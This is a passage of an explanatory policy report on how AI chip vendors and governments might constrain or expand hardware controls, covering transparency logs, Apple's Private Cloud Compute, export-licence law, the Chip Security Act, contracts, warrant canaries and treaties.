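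This shows that the code and the file match, but somebody still has to read the code, and a backdoor can look like an ordinary mistake. Aarne and Petrie mention suspicions that the US National Security Agency weakened two encryption standards, even though outsiders could examine both.

A vendor could also publish one version and secretly send another to a single customer. A transparency log makes this much harder. It is a public list of fingerprints, one for every version the vendor has signed. The vendor can add entries but can't remove any without being noticed. The log combines the fingerprints in pairs, then does the same with the results until one fingerprint is left. Changing any entry changes that final fingerprint. Proving that a version is in a log of a million entries takes about 20 fingerprints, few enough to send with the update, so even a chip without an internet connection could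 check the proof.

The vendor could keep two logs and show one of them only to its target. To catch this, outside organisations can record the log's final fingerprint and compare their records, and the chip can require their signatures on that fingerprint. The part of the chip that checks the signatures must be unchangeable, or the vendor could remove the check in an update.

A public log helps against secrecy orders because a vendor cannot ship a special version without leaving an entry in it. The entry shows only that a new version exists, so researchers also need the file itself to find out what changed.

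### Private Cloud Compute

Apple has used a log of this kind since 2024 for Private Cloud Compute, the servers that handle AI requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* explains that the company wanted to process these requests without being able to read or keep them. Each server produces signed evidence of the software it is running. The user's phone checks this evidence against the public log and encrypts the request so that only servers running logged software can read it. If Apple secretly installed a version that copied requests, phones would not send requests to the servers running it.

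Apple also tried to prevent itself from singling out one person. Requests carry no information that identifies the user, and they pass through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address. These measures would make it hard for a government to steer one suspect's requests to a specially altered server.

This goes well beyond a written promise, but Apple still controls much of the system. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security firm's assessment, pointed out that the evidence gives users only limited guarantees because Apple effectively owns the keys behind it. Apple partly addresses this by having an unaffiliated observer monitor its checks on new servers. Apple could also change the iPhone software that consults the log, though researchers might notice.

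Apple promised to publish each new version of the software within 90 days of adding it to the log, and sooner in some cases, so a harmful version could run for weeks before outside researchers could study it. Apple publishes the compiled files for every version but only some of the source code, so outsiders can inspect the system but can't rebuild all of it.

Until June 2026, Private Cloud Compute ran only on Apple's chips in Apple's data centres, according to MacRumors' *Apple's Private AI Will Run on Google's Servers* (2026). Apple then extended it to Google's data centres and Nvidia's GPUs. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* describes a ledger of all the Google hardware involved, designed so that nobody can delete an entry unnoticed. For the components that could do the most harm, the evidence must rest on hardware from at least two independent vendors, so that a compromised vendor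 cannot forge it alone. Patil and Lagar-Cavilla's *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (2026) explains that Google and Apple also built an open-source version of the software that runs beneath Apple's.

Apple said at the time that it would phase in the full set of protections on Google's servers over the summer. In July it added a prompt asking users' permission before sending data to Google, according to MacDailyNews' *Apple intros permission popup for AI features sending data to Google Cloud* (2026). The same month, Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) reported that a researcher using Apple's public testing tools had found a serious flaw in Private Cloud Compute, for which Apple paid him $150,000.

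Only Apple can approve the software, so this is 1-of-1 signing with a public log. The reward is a good sign for public inspection, although software that Apple had signed and published still contained a flaw that could have broken its privacy promise. The two-vendor rule protects less against a government than it seems to, because Apple, Google, Nvidia and Intel, which supplies the processors, are all American, and the United States could put pressure on all of them.

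A chipmaker could copy the log fairly easily, but it would need to reverse one part of the design. In Apple's system, the customer's device checks the vendor's server. An AI chip would have to check updates from its own maker, so the maker would need to ensure, before selling the chip, that it couldn't change that check later.

### Checking a list without reading it

Some controls can be expanded by changing a list and leaving the code alone, as critics feared would happen with Apple's photo scanner. Publishing a list of child abuse images, or even readable fingerprints of them, would help offenders avoid detection. In *Public Verification for Private Hash Matching*, Scheffler, Kulshrestha and Mayer (2023) looked for ways to let the public check such a list without seeing it. Kulshrestha and Mayer had earlier built a scanner similar to Apple's and warned against using it.

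The paper proposes three checks. Outside groups can certify that they approve the list, and users' devices can verify the certificates. The service can prove that a particular lawful picture is not on the list. It can also guarantee that users will eventually learn if the system wrongly flagged their photos.

Apple could prove whether a particular picture is on its list. If a newspaper worries that its cartoon is there, Apple could scramble the cartoon's fingerprint with the same secret key it used for the list, and prove that the key is the same without revealing it. Anyone could then check whether the result is among the scrambled entries.

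The paper describes its methods as efficient enough to use, but the checks have drawbacks that faster computers would not reduce. Certifying groups must examine illegal images or trust someone who has, and very few organisations may lawfully hold them. The service proves that a picture is absent from the list only if somebody asks about it, and must prove it again after each change to the list. It can't answer every question, because offenders could then find out which images to avoid. Users are told of a false match only after the system has exposed their photos.

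An AI chip's list of permitted countries is much simpler, because the vendor can publish it. A list of individual chips suspected of being smuggled would be harder, since regulators might want to keep it secret. Honest owners might want proof that their chips were not on the list, but so would smugglers.

### Inspecting the chips

All these protections assume that the factory made the chip as designed. Petrie and Aarne propose publishing the guarantee processor's design and comparing it with physical scans of randomly chosen chips. The vendor could keep the rest of the AI chip secret, but inspectors would then have to trust that nothing in the secret part could bypass the guarantee processor.

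Aarne and Petrie suggest testing about one finished device in 1,000 and examining some of those in great detail. If a factory slipped 1,000 altered devices into production, the chance of picking at least one for testing would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. The chance would be more than 99 percent with 5,000 altered devices, but only 1 percent with ten. Sampling would therefore probably catch a change to a whole product line but would probably miss a few chips altered for one customer. To make such targeting harder, Aarne and Petrie suggest assigning chips to customers at random.

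Rival states would also have to agree on who does the testing. Aarne and Petrie want an international body, with representatives of the major blocs present at the factories. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, argues more broadly that governing AI will probably require an institution like the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. Even a perfect inspection covers only the hardware on the day of the test, and an update can later change what the chip does.

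### What a state can still do

Public code, logs and inspections reveal a change but do not prevent it. If the vendor's home state openly passes a law that requires a wider control, these measures will only confirm that the vendor has obeyed it. The audits Apple offered for its image list would have had the same limit. Customers can then protest, refuse the update if the chip lets them, or buy from someone else. The prospect of these responses deters a vendor that would rather comply quietly, but not a government that is willing to demand the change in public.

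A fixed rule prevents changes, but that also means nobody can repair it. If smugglers learn to fool a permanent location check, the check will stay broken for the life of the chip. A chip permanently barred from working in a country will stay barred even if the United States lifts its restrictions on that country. Petrie and Aarne find the same problem with a guaranteed minimum of computation that no later update could take away. A minimum that is too generous leaves room for dangerous work, and one that is too small hardly protects anyone. Nobody could fix a flaw in the minimum without the owners' cooperation.

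A state can also leave the old chips alone and order the vendor to build the next generation differently. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding the new hardware for flexHEG to all the leading AI chips would take one to four years. Figures they cite from the research group Epoch AI suggest that an old generation remains useful for the most advanced AI development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years after a new one goes on sale. A government that wanted to remove a protection would face similar delays, which suggests that a binding design could last roughly four to eight years after the order.

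The protection would last longest for owners who can keep using old chips, such as a hospital that runs the same scanner for a decade. A leading AI company would lose it much sooner because it has to buy the newest chips to compete.

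## Laws, contracts and the home government's power over chipmakers

The American government is best placed to make Nvidia build its next chips differently. Nvidia can leave another country if the government's demands there become intolerable, but its headquarters, its stock listing and much of its engineering staff are in the United States. Moving abroad would hardly help, because American export rules also cover chips that foreign factories make with American software or machinery, which includes nearly every advanced AI chip.

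Defying US export rules can ruin a company. A wilful violation carries a fine of up to $1 million and, for the people responsible, up to 20 years in prison. Without a criminal trial, the Commerce Department can fine a company twice the value of the sale or ban it from exporting.

### Licences and letters

An export licence is permission to ship a controlled product to a particular destination. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can refuse a licence, so it can also attach conditions to one. Under a January 2026 rule published in the Federal Register, a company that wants to sell certain AI chips to China must certify that the chips fall below a performance limit. It must also report how many of them it has shipped in the United States and show that the exports won't delay American customers' orders.

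These conditions concern performance and supply, but BIS could probably also require that a chip report its location or accept a remote lock as a condition of the licence. The vendor could refuse, but it would lose the sale. Export law keeps licence applications confidential, so outsiders might never learn of the condition.

BIS can also write to a single company to require a licence for a product that doesn't need one under the published rules. Nvidia received such a letter on 26 August 2022, covering sales of its A100 and H100 chips to China and Russia. It received another on 9 April 2025 about the H20 and took a charge of $4.5 billion on inventory and orders it could no longer use.

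The public learned of both letters within days because Nvidia had to warn its investors, a duty that a privately owned chipmaker would not have. Other correspondence stays hidden for longer. According to *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026), a Republican senator was demanding Commerce Department letters in December 2026 that would show what officials had told Nvidia about chips reaching China.

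A letter of this kind can make a vendor want to change a chip without ordering it to. Suppose BIS requires a licence for a company's best-selling chip and signals that it will quickly approve versions with a remote lock. Unlike Apple, which contested the FBI's order in court in 2016, the vendor would have no order to contest, because BIS never told it to build a lock.

### Emergency and defence powers

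The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president who has declared a national emergency over a foreign threat block transactions in which foreigners have an interest. A president could use it to stop sales of chips that lack a particular control. Courts limit this power. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the act does not authorise tariffs.

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president make companies accept contracts for national defence and fulfil them before other work. Lawyers disagree about whether it could force a company to make a product it does not already sell, such as firmware with a lock in it. The act also protects companies from damages for anything they do to comply with an order under it, which weakens any contract that promises customers compensation.

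### The government's financial interest

In August 2025 Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from licensed chip sales to China. The arrangement was legally questionable because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and export law forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Nvidia told investors that the government had not published any regulation to put it into effect.

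In December 2025, President Trump announced that he would allow sales of the stronger H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a 25 percent share of the sales. The next month he imposed a 25 percent tariff on such chips when they enter the United States for required testing on their way from Taiwan to China. Beijing has held back large-scale imports, so the government's share has probably brought in little so far.

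The government also took a stake of just under 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, paying $8.9 billion with grants it had already awarded to the company. Intel said the government would have no board seat and would vote with the board on most matters. In June 2026 a Senate defence panel proposed an oversight board and other safeguards for the Pentagon's equity investments, as Williams (2026) reported in *NDAA provisions would reshape Pentagon’s use of ownership stakes in private companies*. However, the Commerce Department made the Intel deal.

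Some of these ties discourage wider controls. A government that takes a share of each sale has a reason not to frighten buyers away with remote locks. But the ties also make it harder for a foreign buyer to judge whether Washington wants a new restriction for security, for revenue or to help a company it partly owns.

Nvidia also has influence over the government. According to CBS News' *Nvidia's "bulldog" lawyer ran $10 million lobbying push for chip sales* (2026), Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, spoke several times a day with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company was lobbying for permission to sell more chips to China. It could use the same access to oppose a control that its customers would hate, but they cannot force it to.

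### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton's bill to require location checks on exported chips has advanced a long way since May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee announced its approval of the House version on 26 March 2026 (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). The vote was 42–0, according to *UNANIMOUS*, a release from Bill Huizenga's office. Huizenga, the version's Republican sponsor, offered a revised text in June as an amendment to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill.

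By July lawmakers were trying to add three export-control measures to the defence bill, and Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, 2026, *LaHood’s priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*). In mid-November the Chip Security Act was one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version (Newsroom America, 2026, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*).

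On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes *Politico* calling this a significant endorsement. Negotiators had not yet settled the final text, so the provisions that follow could still change.

#### What it would require

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which is Huizenga's June text, gives the Commerce Secretary a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported AI chips. The mechanism must reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted a chip to a "destination of concern". It could be

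- a periodic inspection or inventory at the buyer's site,
- a statement from a trusted company, normally an American one that controls the chips, that all of them are accounted for,
- a location check using a landmark server, or
- another method that the Secretary finds convincing.

The Secretary could require different methods for different regions and companies, so a data centre in Germany might need only an inspection while one in Malaysia needed a location check. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the March text, Rehman (2026), who is not a lawyer, objected that "periodic" inspections need not be a surprise, which would give smugglers time to move the evidence.

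The amendment covers only chips for data centres, and its requirements would not apply inside the United States. But it defines a destination of concern as a country under an American arms embargo or "any other country determined by the Secretary". The Secretary could therefore add countries without going back to Congress.

#### Whether it goes beyond location

The U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) covered more than the location of chips. It would have required officials to study "workload verification methods", which check what a chip is computing, and ways to alter the functions of illegally acquired chips. Officials could have recommended additional mechanisms to serve any national security or foreign policy objective the Secretary thought appropriate, and the Secretary would have had to require the ones he or she approved.

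Huizenga's text drops these passages. It still requires officials to study enhancements within two years of enactment and again in each of the next three years. They must examine ways to prevent tampering and "any other method the Secretary determines appropriate" to prevent unauthorised use. The Secretary may then require an enhancement within two years of the study, so a new function could become compulsory as late as seven years after the law passes. The requirement would apply when someone exports or transfers a chip, so it would not cover chips that stay where they are.

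The amendment also provides that nothing in it directs the Secretary to require mechanisms that hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would stop a chip from working outside a permitted area.) This clause does not forbid the Secretary from requiring a kill switch, though a court might conclude that Congress meant to keep kill switches out of this scheme. Even then, the amendment leaves the government's powers under other laws intact, including its power over export licences.

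A vendor that wanted a firm limit would need Congress to write that the Secretary "may not" require a kill switch under this or any other export law. The changes since 2025 are still encouraging for vendors because they show that public debate can narrow a control before it becomes law.

#### What happens to the data

The Commerce Department could keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user. It could make designers, manufacturers, sellers and distributors supply this information, and require reports whenever a check could not rule out that a chip had been diverted.

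The amendment does not restrict this record to smuggling investigations or set a date for deleting entries, so officials could also use it to see which foreign companies were building the largest AI data centres, or cite it as evidence in a trade dispute. When they design enhancements, officials must prioritise reducing risks to confidentiality and cybersecurity, but this is a weaker duty than a ban on other uses.

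Two sections of the existing export law would also apply. Section 1761(h) limits the public release of companies' information, which protects them from competitors more than from the government. Section 1762 exempts export-control decisions from most of the ordinary rules on judicial review, so a cloud company in Malaysia would struggle to bring a challenge in an American court if its data were misused.

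### Chips that need a licence to start

Bill Foster, the Chip Security Act's Democratic cosponsor, wants to go further. In May 2025 he told Reuters that he planned a bill to track chips and prevent them from booting without a proper licence. In November 2026, according to Newsroom America, he said he would introduce stricter legislation in the new year requiring a chip's operating licence to be verified before the chip could connect.

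The difference is clearest when a check fails. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 chips and the check wrongly fails one in a thousand. Under Huizenga's amendment, the company could have time to repair the mechanism or verify the chips before it reported the 100 failures. Under a strict boot rule, those 100 chips would not start. If Washington stopped renewing the company's licences, the company could eventually lose the use of all 100,000.

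Foster has a serious argument for boot licences, because a location report can only show investigators that a chip may be in China, where they cannot seize it, whereas a chip that will not start is useless to a smuggler. But boot licences also make it much easier to expand the controls, since officials could add a condition at each renewal. They could turn a rule about smuggling into a rule about which models a customer trains, without any new hardware.

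### The remote access rule of November 2026

The government can also widen its controls without changing any chip. On 15 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released a rule on remote access to advanced chips, meant to stop Chinese companies that cannot import the chips from renting access to them in a third country. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau described the aim as aligning controls on remote access with those on physical shipments. McQue (2026), in *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout*, called the earlier situation a loophole.

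*BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes an American rule on advanced chips. The rule requires a licence if a data centre uses the chips to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China or another country under an American arms embargo. It also requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American-owned buyers.

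The rule took effect on 19 November, four days after its release. A company in Malaysia that had planned a data centre around the old rules now needed permission for new chips. According to the announcement, the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, the president's security staff. BIS's assurances about how it intends to use a control are less reliable if other parts of the government can write its rules.

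The new rule also makes location checks less likely to be enough, because a chip's owner now has to know who is renting it and who owns that customer. Officials enforcing the rule may therefore ask for technical evidence about users or their work, much as the 2025 Senate bill proposed.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, refused a demand from its own government, though the dispute was over terms of use rather than a device. The Pentagon demanded permission to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic did not allow the military to use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. In February the Pentagon threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act or to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

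Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced the supply-chain designation. Anthropic sued in March. On 26 March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, suspended the measures after finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. But on 8 April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. The rulings left Anthropic shut out of Pentagon contracts but able to work with other agencies, and neither was a final decision on whether the government had acted lawfully.

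The dispute shows that a company can refuse its home government and get some protection from the courts. But the Pentagon could buy from Anthropic's competitors, so it had less need to force the company to comply. A chipmaker that refused to add a control would be in a weaker position, because the government could withhold the licences the company needs to sell to other customers.

### Purpose limits and expiry dates in law

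Congress could restrict a control to one purpose by law, for example by allowing officials to use location data only to investigate smuggling. Courts and inspectors general would enforce the limit, and Congress could strengthen it by giving chip owners a right to sue. The president could not lawfully ignore the limit, but Congress could repeal it.

Congress has removed legal protections from data held by the Commerce Department before. The law kept census answers confidential until 1942, when Congress let the department share them with other agencies for the war. The following year the Census Bureau gave the Secret Service the names and addresses of people of Japanese ancestry in Washington, a disclosure the earlier law would have barred.

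Congress could also give a control an expiry date, which can end it. A power that the FBI had used since 2001 to collect business records lapsed in March 2020 when Congress, after several extensions, failed to agree on another. But when the main export-control law expired in 2001, presidents used emergency powers to keep its rules in force until Congress passed a new law in 2018. Congress would therefore also have to bar the president from continuing an expired chip control under another law.

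### Contracts and money in escrow

A chipmaker could agree by contract to pay its customers damages if it expanded a control on their chips. Courts or arbitrators, possibly outside the United States, would enforce the contract. They would be unlikely to order the chipmaker to break American law, so the contract should require payment whenever an update restricts the customer's chips, even if a government ordered the update. The chipmaker could then obey the law and still owe the money.

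The home government could also override a vendor's contractual liability to its customers. The Defense Production Act already protects companies from damages for obeying orders issued under it, and Congress could pass a broader immunity, as it did for phone companies that had helped with surveillance. But a tribunal in Singapore might ignore an American immunity and let the customer collect from the vendor's assets there.

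Such a contract would also reveal how likely the vendor thinks an order is. If the vendor expects to owe $10 billion after an order and puts the chance at 1 percent a year, the promise has an expected cost of about $100 million a year. At 20 percent, the expected cost would be $2 billion a year. If a vendor says an order is almost unthinkable but will not sign such a contract at any reasonable price, customers have reason to doubt it, although the vendor may simply be cautious.

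The vendor could deposit money in escrow with an independent bank, which would pay it to customers if an auditor found that the vendor had expanded the control. Customers would then not have to pursue the vendor for payment. The deposit is the hostage from Raub's model, with the advantage that it goes to the people harmed. The bank would enforce the arrangement under its own country's law, so the vendor should choose a bank outside its home state's reach. That is difficult if the deposit is in dollars, because large dollar payments usually pass through American banks, and a US president can order those banks to block them.

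The deposit would also have to be very large. The April 2025 letter about the H20 cost Nvidia $4.5 billion in one quarter, so a $2 billion deposit would not stop the company from giving in to a similar threat. Damages and escrow also work only if someone finds out that the vendor widened the control, so they fit best with the public update logs that engineers have proposed.

### Warrant canaries

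A warrant canary is a regular public statement that a company has not received a certain kind of secret order. If an order arrives, the company stops publishing the statement, and readers can infer why. This relies on the view that American law cannot easily force a company to lie, even though it may forbid the company to disclose the order. No court has settled whether that view is right.

In November 2013 Apple wrote that it had never received an order under Section 215 of the Patriot Act, the law behind much of the government's secret collection of records. Its later reports omitted the statement. Some readers took this as a sign that Apple had received such an order. But the Justice Department had also changed its rules on how companies could report national security requests, which could have explained the omission, so Apple's customers could not tell which explanation was true.

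A warrant canary is a regular statement that a company has received no secret government order, which the company stops publishing if it receives one. Only the readers who check a canary enforce it, and it can warn them only once. A home state can defeat it by ordering the company to keep publishing it, or by forbidding the company to disclose whether an order exists. The British secrecy duty would probably make removing a canary risky. A canary also gives no warning of a licence condition or an official's private request unless its wording covers them.

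### Treaty supervision

The commitments above bind the vendor or rely on the home state to limit itself. A treaty would give other states a role. The United States and China could agree, for instance, that controls on AI chips may report a chip's location but never disable it, and let international inspectors examine the firmware. Threshold signing could help enforce the agreement technically by requiring several independent parties to approve an update.

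If one state broke the treaty, the others would enforce it by withdrawing their own concessions. No court could stop the United States from leaving. A later act of Congress overrides a treaty in American law, and presidents have withdrawn from arms-control treaties. In November 2020, for example, the United States left the Open Skies Treaty, which lets members fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over one another's territory, after giving the required six months' notice. A notice period would still help, since buyers could disconnect chips or find other suppliers before wider controls took effect.

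No such treaty exists, and one would be hard to negotiate. Washington uses chip controls to slow China's progress in AI, and it would have to give up part of that advantage in exchange for Chinese promises.

### Who should decide

All these arrangements are desirable only if a vendor ought to be able to resist its government, and many people would say it ought not. Voters cannot remove the head of Nvidia as they can a president or a legislator, and export controls are part of foreign policy. If a company could permanently limit what its chips may check, it would be deciding a question of national security for everyone, including people who never bought a chip.

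AI strengthens this objection because nobody knows which controls will be needed. Suppose that in 2030 researchers discover that a certain kind of training can easily produce a dangerous weapon. A vendor that had made location checks impossible to expand would have prevented the government from stopping such training on chips already in use. The vendor may also have a commercial motive for its pledge, since narrow controls help it sell more chips.

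The objection is most convincing when a legislature has debated a wider control and passed a public law. It is much weaker when an official makes a private request or attaches a confidential condition to a licence, because voters cannot judge a decision they do not know about. A pledge to refuse informal and secret demands, but obey a published law after any court challenge, would leave the decision with elected legislators. It would also be easier for an American vendor to keep than a promise to refuse every demand.

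Foreign customers would get less from such a pledge. Brazilians can't vote in American elections, and an act of Congress that disabled a Brazilian hospital's chips would harm it as much as a secret order would. The pledge would give the hospital some warning and a chance to object in public. Brazil's government might also want a say, and could ask for one as a condition of allowing the chips into the country.
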